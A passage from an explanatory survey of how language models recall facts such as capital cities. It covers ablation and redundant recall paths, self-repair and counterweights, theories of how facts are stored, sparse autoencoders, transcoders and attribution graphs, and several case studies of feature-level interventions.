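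"Fact Finding" describes an attempt to work out how a model's early layers recall which sport an athlete plays. The researchers essentially gave up after six to seven person-months. They thought memorised facts offer little structure to find. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball, so there is no reason for training to produce meaningful intermediate steps, and five layers with about 10,000 neurons each could encode 1,500 athletes in a great many ways. They recommended treating these layers as a black box and studying the vectors they output. Capitals are probably similar, since Canberra can't easily be guessed from the country's name, although Mexico City can.

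The failure concerns individual neurons and layers. Facts could still be localised more coarsely, since five consecutive MLPs out of 32 are a fairly small part of the model.

### More than one route to the answer

Hochman and colleagues looked for redundancy directly, by searching for several ways through the same model. They used the same facts as in their tests of necessity and sufficiency, and the same models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). The method relies on two operations at the subject's position:

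1. **Lock.** Copy the subject's vector after a given layer into all later layers. This is how the researchers found the layer at which the vector is ready, on average layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen.
2. **Isolate.** Choose a few layers, for example 4 and 8. Feed the subject's original token vector straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 straight into layer 8. In the skipped layers, insert the vectors of a different subject, so that anything later positions read from them is wrong.

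For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the other subject might be Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" rather than "English", it didn't need the skipped layers. The search starts from the token vector, skips as many layers as it can while the model still answers correctly, and repeats this from the new layer until the vector is ready.

The resulting paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the token vector as one step, so usually no single layer looked up the fact. The paper's title calls the process non-contiguous, which fits Qwen better than Llama. In Qwen, 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, but in Llama only 33.1% did. Most Llama paths ran through the first few layers in order. The operations act on whole layers, so they can't show how much the MLPs and attention each contribute.

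Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue past the point where the vector is normally ready. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, it found a different path that also produced the right answer. The two paths for a fact can share layers, but on average they differed a good deal:

| | Llama, usual path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, usual path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
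| Average number of steps | 5.9 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the vector is ready | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They searched for only two kinds of path and took the longest possible jump each time, so they expect that they missed other paths.

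The purpose of the alternative paths is less clear. Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may never use them in a normal run, and that they could be remnants of training. The paths' exact position also depends on the method. They ended about three to four layers later when the researchers filled the skipped layers with the last valid vector for the right subject instead of another subject's. The experiment does establish that deeper layers can often produce the right answer from the subject's token vector when the usual layers don't contribute. This complicates any experiment that removes those layers.

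### Repair or release?

Backup heads are one example of what researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues named it the hydra effect in 2023, after observing it between layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model. They also described late MLPs that lower the score of the leading answer. Rushing and Nanda later studied self-repair more systematically and concluded that it was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

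Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a model that seem to compensate for a removed component were active all along. In their account, these parts, which they call counterweights, oppose that component in the intact model. Once it is removed, they have less to oppose, and the score recovers somewhat.

To test this, they needed more than a comparison of "present" and "removed". They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as a correct and an incorrect claim about the same subject, and asked the model for a verdict. They then set an important upstream neuron to various "doses" of its normal signal. A dose of 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value for the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. They claim that a downstream part's contribution to the correct verdict follows a straight line:

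*contribution = constant + slope × dose*

A hypothetical neuron with a constant of 1 and a slope of −3 contributes −2 in the normal run, which works against the right verdict, and +1 at a dose of 0. A researcher who sees only these two points may conclude that the neuron switched on to repair the damage, although the same formula gives its contribution in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 neurons and other small parts across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They picked these parts because their weights favour or suppress words related to truth and falsity. According to the abstract, 68 of them follow the linear rule, but these 68 were only shown to have a slope reliably different from zero. The evidence for a straight line comes from a separate check, in which lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² between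 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be perfect). The researchers acknowledge that another smooth curve might fit equally well. Of the 68 parts, 52 were counterweights, and the other 16 passed the signal on.

The same pattern appears in a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Of the ten heads that the intervention could affect, seven followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

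This is at best suggestive evidence about factual recall. The statements came from a collection of facts, but judging whether a statement is true is a different task from producing "Paris", and Ahmad and colleagues say they don't know whether the result extends to text generation. Counterweights also can't easily account for the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found. In that work, the deeper layers produced "German" from Merkel's token vector while the skipped layers held vectors for Gates. Lifting a general suppression of the leading answer wouldn't select the right language.

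How to read an ablation depends on whether a counterweight or a backup is involved. If a component adds 4 points to the score for "Paris" and a counterweight takes away 3 in response, removing the component lowers the score by only 1 point. That drop correctly measures the component's net effect in the intact model, but not its own contribution. If a backup holds the fact separately, the same 1-point drop means that the model can recall the fact without the component.

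### Two theories of storage

Theorists have used models small enough for proofs to study how a transformer could store facts. Most of this work treats the weights as an associative memory. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. They assume that the vectors for all subjects, relations and answers are perpendicular and have length 1, and that no two subjects share an answer for the same relation. The MLP receives the sum of the vectors for "France" and "capital", and each neuron squares its input.

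For every possible pair of subject and answer, the MLP has a neuron that responds to the subject and to any relation connecting the two. The neuron for France and Paris matches both "France" and "capital", so its input is 2 and its activation is 4, all of which is added to the score for "Paris". "Rome" gets 1 from the France-Rome neuron, which matches only "France", and 1 from the Italy-Rome neuron, which matches only "capital". "Paris" therefore scores higher, 4 to 2. In this model the fact is stored in one place, and removing the France-Paris neuron would delete it.

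Such a memory is wasteful. Two more neurons per pair allow the MLP to recover a missing relation or subject, so 200 subjects and 200 answers would already require 120,000 neurons. A real model would presumably have to let facts share neurons, which is possible if their vectors overlap. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer transformer with random, overlapping vectors. For short inputs, the transformer can store a number of associations roughly proportional to its number of parameters. But the overlaps cause interference, and with longer inputs the model needs either more training examples or more parameters than the minimum. When facts share neurons like this, removing one neuron would slightly weaken many facts instead of deleting a single fact.

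In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (May 2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose a different role for the MLP. They suggest that the subject's vector already contains the sum of its attributes, so the vector for France would include components for Paris, French, the euro and so on. The MLP would only select the component that matches the relation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can work this way with vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of subjects.

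They also trained small one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects, and tested whether the MLP was storing facts or selecting them:

1. Train the model, including the subject vectors, until it has memorised all the facts.
2. Freeze the MLP, and replace all the facts with new random ones.
3. Calculate new subject vectors that encode the new facts in the same format as the old ones.
4. Test the model on the new facts without further training.

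An MLP that had memorised the old facts should fail completely, but the frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy, so it must have learned a general way of selecting attributes. As a control, Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test with models whose subject vectors had stayed random during training, and accuracy was near chance. This control is weaker than it looks, because step 3 depends on a format that these models never developed.

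The two accounts also predict different mistakes when a model is too small for its facts. In one such model with learned subject vectors, 84% of the errors were other attributes of the right subject, as if it had answered "French" when asked for the capital of France. With random vectors and similar overall accuracy, the share was 39%.

The evidence from full-sized language models is only correlational. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict an attribute from the subject's vector in three models, using facts from Wikipedia that the models could recall. At the best layer, the classifiers ranked the right answer first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The input vectors already contained some of this information, but accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the network.

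That leaves a role for both theories. "Angela Merkel" takes several tokens, so no single input vector could contain her attributes, and some layers have to assemble one that does. Associative memories in early MLPs could do this, and later layers could select from the result. A country with a one-token name might need less assembly. In GPT-2 small, Lv and colleagues found that one attention head could turn the raw token vectors of some countries into their capitals, as the geometric account predicts.

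### What removing one part can show

If a model still answers "Paris" after a researcher ablates one MLP, it may not have used that MLP for this fact. Alternatively, deeper layers may have compensated, a component that normally suppresses the answer may have suppressed it less, or the MLP may have made only one of many small contributions. The researcher can't distinguish these explanations from the ablation alone. It is uncertain whether models use alternative paths in normal runs, but even if they don't, they may use them after an ablation.

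If the model fails, the result is more informative, but the weights that hold the association may still be intact in a later layer. So a developer who disables the usual route to dangerous knowledge can't assume the model has lost it.

The result can also depend on how the researcher removes the part. Ahmad and colleagues calculate that the dose differs depending on whether a neuron is set to zero, to its average or to its value on another prompt, and that it also varies from prompt to prompt. Two teams that ablate the same neuron by different methods could therefore measure different amounts of compensation even if neither made a mistake. They could also find different sufficient paths for the same fact, which is an instance of non-identifiability.

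The natural remedy is to remove a part together with its possible backups, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and testing a fact with three or four routes would require removing larger sets. Removing more parts also makes the model more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the fact.

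## How are sparse autoencoders used to trace a recall circuit?

Individual neurons were poor units for explaining how Pythia-2.8b recalls an athlete's sport. One difficulty is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron in Pythia-70M, a very small six-layer model, that seems to respond both to the beginnings and ends of sentences and to words in sentences that contain capital letters or numbers. They couldn't tell what the neuron contributed to the task they were studying.

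The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. On a flat surface, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular, but three arrows can point 120 degrees apart, one each for France, Italy and Japan. A vector of length 1 along the France arrow measures 1 on that arrow and −0.5 on the other two, so a component that ignores negative values registers only France. If France and Italy are both present, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works best when few concepts are present at once. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

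### Splitting a vector into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition by finding these directions. Researchers train it on activation vectors that they collect while the language model processes ordinary text. An encoder turns a vector *x* into a list of feature activations *f*, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the list. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, write the two steps as follows (with different letters):

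*f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)*

*x̂ = D f + c*

*E* is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature, and *D* is the decoder matrix, with one column per feature. Each column of *D* is a direction in the model's own vector space, and this direction is the feature. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned offsets, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

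*loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)*

The first term is the squared distance between the vector and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most activations to zero, and the researcher sets its strength, λ. The columns of *D* must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the columns very long.

Pythia-70M's vectors have 512 numbers, and Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for it with 64 times as many features, or 32,768. At a typical token, only 54 to 108 of these features were active in the residual stream, depending on the layer. The reconstructions captured 85% to 96% of the variance, but replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction still raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58.

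Two common variants replace the ReLU. A top-k SAE keeps the *k* largest activations and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty to stay sparse. JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold, sets the activation to zero below it and leaves it unchanged above it. If four features have the values 3.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −1.0 before this step, ReLU keeps the first three, top-k with *k* = 2 keeps 3.0 and 0.4, and JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps only 3.0. The penalty in the formula above also weakens features that should be strongly active, and both variants avoid this.

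The SAE's features don't come with labels, so researchers usually look at the texts on which a feature is most active and the output tokens it promotes, then give it a name such as "France". Marks and colleagues asked people to rate how interpretable neurons and SAE features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Random neurons scored 33 on average, random SAE features scored 53, and the 30 most important features for one of their tasks scored 62. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found the features less clear.

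### From paired prompts to a circuit

Marks and colleagues developed a procedure for building circuits from SAE features, which they call sparse feature circuits. They tested it on grammar, for instance on whether a model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is", and not on factual recall. Applied to the running example, it would go like this:

1. Collect pairs of prompts that differ only in the country, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is".
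2. Run the model on both prompts, and encode the activations at each layer and token position with the SAE for that layer.
3. For each feature, estimate how the Paris-minus-Rome score in the France run would change if the feature took its value from the Italy run.
4. Average the estimates over all pairs, and keep the features above a chosen threshold.
5. Score the connections between the remaining features in a similar way, and keep the strongest.
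6. Check the result by ablating or swapping features in the model.

The averaging in step 4 assumes that words in the same position play the same role in each prompt. This works for "France" and "Italy", but "Papua New Guinea" takes several tokens and shifts everything after it. For prompts that don't line up, Marks and colleagues add up each feature's effects over all positions before averaging, which loses information about where the feature acted.

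Exact activation patching would need a separate run of the model for every candidate in step 3. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs in Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

*estimated effect = slope × (activation in the Italy run − activation in the France run)*

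The slope, or gradient, is the rate at which the Paris-minus-Rome score changes when the feature's activation rises slightly in the France run. Backpropagation, the same calculation that models use in training, gives the slopes for all features at once. The numbers below are hypothetical:

| Feature at the country's position | France run | Italy run | Slope | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
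| "France" | 4.0 | 0 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| "Italy" | 0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.75 |
| "European country" | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Replacing the "France" feature's activation should lower the score from 5.0 to about 2.6. The "Italy" feature gets a large score although it is inactive in the France run, because switching it on would favour Rome. The "European country" feature hardly differs between the prompts, so a threshold of 0.1, which Marks and colleagues used for some of their circuits, would exclude it.

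An edge score multiplies two slopes by the change in the earlier feature's activation. Suppose each unit of the "France" feature directly adds 0.5 to a later "say Paris" feature, and each unit of "say Paris" adds 0.8 to the output score. If the "France" feature goes from 4.0 to 0, the edge score is 0.8 × 0.5 × (0 − 4.0) = −1.6. Two thirds of the "France" feature's estimated effect therefore passes through "say Paris", and the rest through other paths.

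Marks and colleagues also include the part of the vector that the SAE failed to reconstruct, *x − x̂*, as a separate error node, which they score like a feature. The features and the error node add up exactly to the original vector, so the model behaves as it did before. But an error node is a whole vector with no label, so if it carries much of the effect, the circuit shows where something important happens without explaining what it is.

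### When the slope is misleading

Attribution patching assumes that a feature's effect on the score is linear. Suppose a later component adds 1 point to the score for each unit of the "France" feature, up to a maximum of 2.5. At an activation of 4.0, the component is at its maximum, so the slope is zero and so is the estimated effect. Yet setting the feature to zero would lower the score by 2.5. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes this problem, known as saturation, as a common reason such circuits lack important intermediate nodes.

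Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope over several points between the two activations, and Marks and colleagues use ten. In this example the points are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is 1 at the seven points below 2.5 and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.7 and the estimate is 0.7 × (0 − 4.0) = −2.8, reasonably close to the true −2.5. Averaging takes more computation, which grows with the number of points and the depth of the model. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, Hanna and colleagues found that integrated gradients gave more faithful results than plain attribution patching on many tasks, though exact patching sometimes did better than either.

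Marks and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 30 grammar prompts. Plain attribution patching was mostly accurate for SAE features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. This matters for factual recall because, in the standard account, early MLPs at the subject's position enrich the representation of "France". A study that used only plain attribution patching could miss part of that stage, although the error may differ in larger models and on other tasks.

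Kramár and colleagues identified cancellation as another cause of missed components. Suppose a component adds 3.0 points to the score directly, while a later component responds to it by taking away 2.5. The true total is 0.5. If the linear estimate overstates the later response by 20%, that response becomes −3.0 and the estimated total is zero. Counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues describe would create this situation. To address it, Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimates repeatedly, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average their absolute values so that opposing effects don't cancel every time.

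They also recommend testing the highest-ranked components with exact patching. This removes false positives, but it can't recover a component that the estimate wrongly ranked near the bottom. They therefore patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network's later response to a patch, rather than to the curve of the patched component itself. In three model families, the curvature of the whole later network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They propose adding the next term of the approximation, which for a single feature is

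*½ × curvature × (change in activation)²*

If this term is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. The correction requires one more backward pass. A version that applies it in five steps along the path cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. A single correction would not help in the saturation example, because the curve is flat at 4.0 and the extra term is also zero. Several steps would help there, for the same reason that integrated gradients do. Zhang and Wang haven't measured how much error the SAE's own encoder adds.

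### How much of the behaviour a feature circuit covers

Marks and colleagues' SAE circuits accounted for most of the models' performance on the grammar tasks with about 100 nodes in Pythia-70M and 500 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half of the models' performance. The researchers note that this comparison favours the SAE circuits, because a single error node can carry far more information than a neuron. When they removed the error nodes in the residual stream, performance collapsed.

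They also left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early features tend to respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. This problem would be worse in a study of capitals. A circuit found with France and Italy can hardly include the early features for Mongolia, which are part of what the study is meant to explain.

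For their detailed case study, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold to get even smaller circuits that they could label by hand, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

The last step is to change the features and check whether the model's output changes as expected. To turn France into Italy, a researcher can subtract the contributions of the active "France" features from the vector and add those of the "Italy" features. Makelov and colleagues ran edits of this kind in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. SAE features gave them less control over the model's answers than directions computed from labelled examples, such as one direction for each name. Some SAEs had also learned only the stronger of two relevant concepts, or had split a simple two-way distinction into many features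 with no clear meaning. The model may therefore represent France well even if an SAE has no "France" feature.

Marks and colleagues had more success editing a classifier. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found a circuit of 67 features in Pythia-70M and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to a person's profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's answers almost stopped depending on gender. Ablating 55 random features had practically no effect, but this is weak evidence that the choice of features mattered, because nearly all of an SAE's features are inactive on any given text.

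### Why transcoders replaced SAEs in circuit tracing

SAEs can describe the vector that enters an MLP and the vector that leaves it, but not what the MLP does in between. The slope from an earlier feature to a later one depends on which neurons are active, so it changes with the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. From that prompt alone, a researcher can't tell whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether Polish surnames always do.

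Their solution is the transcoder, a sparse network that takes the MLP's input and imitates its output. It has the same form as an SAE, but a different target:

*loss = ‖MLP(x) − transcoder(x)‖² + λ · (sum of the feature activations)*

The researcher can then put the transcoder in the place of the MLP. At a single token position, one feature's direct contribution to a later feature becomes a simple product:

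*contribution = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)*

The expression in brackets depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt. If it is 0.5 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4.0, the contribution is 2.0. To find a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from a late feature, keep its largest contributors, and repeat the search from each of them. Contributions that pass through an attention head still depend on the prompt, because the head's attention weights do. The step from "France" to "is" passes through an attention head, so even a transcoder gives no fixed weight for it.

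The extra clarity of transcoders apparently comes with few drawbacks. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, they were about as sparse and accurate as SAEs, or better. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each type without knowing which was which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features.

Ordinary transcoders cover one layer each, which can lead to long chains of nearly identical features. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They therefore used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer, but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. This shortened the average path on a capital-analogy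 prompt from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the model does build up its representation of Copenhagen over several layers, the graph leaves that process out.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders to draw an attribution graph, which describes how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders isn't accurate enough on its own. In an 18-layer model, the version with transcoders produced the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases, which excluded tokens that were easy to predict or that the original model got wrong. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoders' errors and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. These adjustments force the outputs to match exactly, so the match isn't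 evidence that the transcoders work in the same way as the MLPs.

With these values fixed, every interaction between features is a multiplication, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A "say Paris" feature at "is" might receive 2.0 from "France", 1.2 from "capital" and −0.4 from an error node, for a total of 2.8. Besides the active features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the errors and the most likely outputs.

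Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The method takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then multiplies the edges along each path and adds up the paths. If "France" supplies half of the input to "say Paris", which supplies 60% of the input to the output "Paris", that route gives "France" an influence of 0.30. The researcher keeps the most influential nodes up to a chosen threshold. The results for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, show how much this choice matters:

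| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to the recall prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One path ran from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, and another ran from the name to features related to basketball. Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the answer but had much less effect on the other group. This agrees well with the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues. However, how the features are grouped is partly a matter of judgement. The Michael Jordan group also includes features for other celebrities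 and one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

Fixing the attention weights creates the largest gap in these graphs. An attribution graph can show that information about France reached the final position, but not why a head attended to "France", and for some prompts that is what needs explaining. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced "B" back to the option labelled B but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Error nodes can be just as unhelpful. When a request for malware was written in scrambled letters, they made up almost the entire graph at the scrambled words.

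The graph also leaves out inactive features, even when the model's answer depends on their staying inactive. Each graph covers only one prompt, and another prompt may involve different features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and found no feature that was active in all of them. To describe a general circuit for capitals, a researcher would have to compare many graphs and decide which features count as the same.

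Since a graph describes the substitute model, its predictions need testing in the original. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature, which is good but far from perfect. Predictions were worse many layers after the intervention. In the case studies, the researchers typically changed whole groups of features and reported the range of layers with the largest effect, so those results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is.

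*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that lets other researchers use the method. The library needs only a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders, and it works with models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default it explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability, but the user can instead choose a difference between two tokens, such as Paris minus Rome. It can also set any feature to a new value and rerun the model. The library doesn't train transcoders, so the graph depends on which set the user loads, and a newly trained set may contain different features.

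## What have feature-level studies found about capital cities?

The best-known attribution graph about a capital city comes from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could do this by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by using a memorised direct link between Dallas and Austin.

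### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, drew an attribution graph for the prompt, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the "capital" features activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. The "Texas" features and this group together raise the score of "Austin". They think the memorised shortcut also contributes.

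They then checked the graph by inhibiting groups of features in Haiku itself, setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. When they inhibited "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "capital", the "say a capital" features weakened and "Texas" stayed much the same. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

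In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland to find features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Replacing Texas with places other than US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

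The size of these pushes limits the conclusion, because a negative multiple does more than remove a contribution, as with the memory head that Yu and colleagues reversed in Pythia-1.4b. The swap shows that the model can get from a state to its capital and that the "Texas" features feed this step. It doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Some of the agreement between features is also automatic, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in the model's answer.

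The researchers present the case as proof that this mechanism exists, but don't claim to know how common it is. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter.

### Groups of features for countries and relations

Success rates are available for simpler, one-step facts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model, with ready-made SAEs that have 16,384 features for the residual stream at each layer. The facts were the capital, currency and language of ten countries, all of which the model knew. Instead of sorting features by hand, the researchers grouped them by a rule:

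1. Run the model on a prompt that gives three countries with their capitals and then asks for China's. At each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their activations across the prompt's tokens is above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large body of text.
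4. Treat each set of features that are still linked as a group.

Before intervention, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. When the researchers set the China group to zero, "Madrid" became the most likely answer at 39%, followed by other capitals. When they set the capital group to zero, the probability was split among words such as "the", "China" and "Beijing". They found the same China group with prompts about the capital and the currency.

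To steer the model, Deng and colleagues set the group for the country in the question to zero and amplified another country's group. They did the same with relations, and with both at once. The questions had a different format from the prompts used to find the groups. A trial succeeded if the model gave the right answer for the new country, the new relation or both:

| What the researchers changed | Whole group | Most influential single feature |
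|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

For example, a question about China's currency produced "Abuja" when they swapped in the groups for Nigeria and for capitals.

These rates are high partly because the researchers chose the groups by hand from several per prompt, preferring those whose removal changed the answer in the expected way. The groups had therefore already passed a similar test before the steering began. Steering a whole group also changes more features than steering a single one, which could account for some of the group's advantage. The researchers could not have relied on the features' labels alone to choose groups, because none of the groups from prompts about Spain contained a feature whose description mentioned Spain.

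The links show that features are active in the same places, but not that information passes between them, so the groups aren't circuits in the usual sense either. If a prompt mentions China once, all the features that respond only to that word will activate together, whether or not one affects another.

Eight of the ten country groups began in the first layer, while the relation groups lay in the second half of the network. Deng and colleagues describe the relation groups as promoting words of the right kind, such as cities or currencies, similar to the role Chughtai and colleagues gave to relation heads. The same method worked much less well for verbs, where the model had to give, for instance, a synonym or a past tense. Average success was 48% for changing the verb and 19% for changing the verb and relation together. The clear separation between a country and a fact about it may not extend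 to other kinds of knowledge.

### "Texas" at two positions

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, looked for the intermediate "Texas" without an SAE. They used Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers, and a technique called the Jacobian lens. Unlike the logit lens, it takes account of the layers above, by estimating how a small change in the vector would affect the final output, on average over many texts. This gives each word a direction *d* at every layer. To swap Texas for California in a vector *h*, the researchers compute

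*new h = h − (h · d_Texas) d_Texas + s · |h · d_Texas| d_California*

If *h* measures 3 along the "Texas" direction, the edit removes those 3 and adds 4 × 3 = 12 along the "California" direction, because the strength used here is *s* = 4.

The study had 46 questions about US cities, where the answer was the state capital, and 51 about cities elsewhere, where the answer was the country's capital. The model answered only 25 of the US questions and 30 of the others correctly, and the analysis covers only those. In most of the errors, the model named the state or country instead of its capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa.

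In the US questions, the state was typically among the top five words at the city's position from layer 7 on. At the final position, the state appeared before the capital in 92% of the questions, at median layers 23 and 27. This looks like two steps, from city to state and then from state to capital. In 77% of the world questions, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier, as one would expect if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital.

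Zahedi and colleagues then tested these impressions by editing the vectors. The table gives the share of trials in which the model switched to the new state's or country's capital:

| Edit | US questions | World questions |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's position | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at that position | 65% | 85% |
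| Swap the state or country at the final position | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never redirected the answer.

In both sets, the order in which words became readable was a poor guide to which edits would change the answer. In the world questions, the order suggested a memorised shortcut, yet changing the country redirected nearly every answer, more reliably than changing the city did. Perhaps the model gets from the country to its capital before it passes anything to the final position, so both words could appear there together. An edit this strong may also force the model onto a route it seldom uses. In the US questions, "Texas" and then "Austin" became readable at the final position, but changing "Texas" there almost never produced the new state's capital. On the Dallas question, the edited model answered "California".

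Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model derives the capital from the state information at the city's position and doesn't use the copy at the final position. They may be right, but the failed swap is weaker evidence than the successful one. In their other experiments, word directions added at the final position mostly worked by determining the next word. The failed swap may therefore have made the model more likely to output "California" without changing which state's capital it looked up.

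Another test measured plain recall, using prompts that listed five countries and their capitals and then named a sixth country. Swapping the sixth country's direction for another country's produced the other country's capital in 73% of 100 pairs. Copying in the other country's whole vector from another prompt worked in 99%, so the single direction misses some of what the model uses.

### Changing the country but not the continent

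If swapping a set of features changes a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the features carry information about the state, but they may also carry other information. The RAVEL benchmark tests for this by requiring a change to one attribute of a city that leaves a related attribute alone. For example, replacing the "country" features on a prompt about Toronto with their values from a prompt about Tokyo should make the model place Toronto in Japan, but still in North America. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the benchmark to four public sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*.

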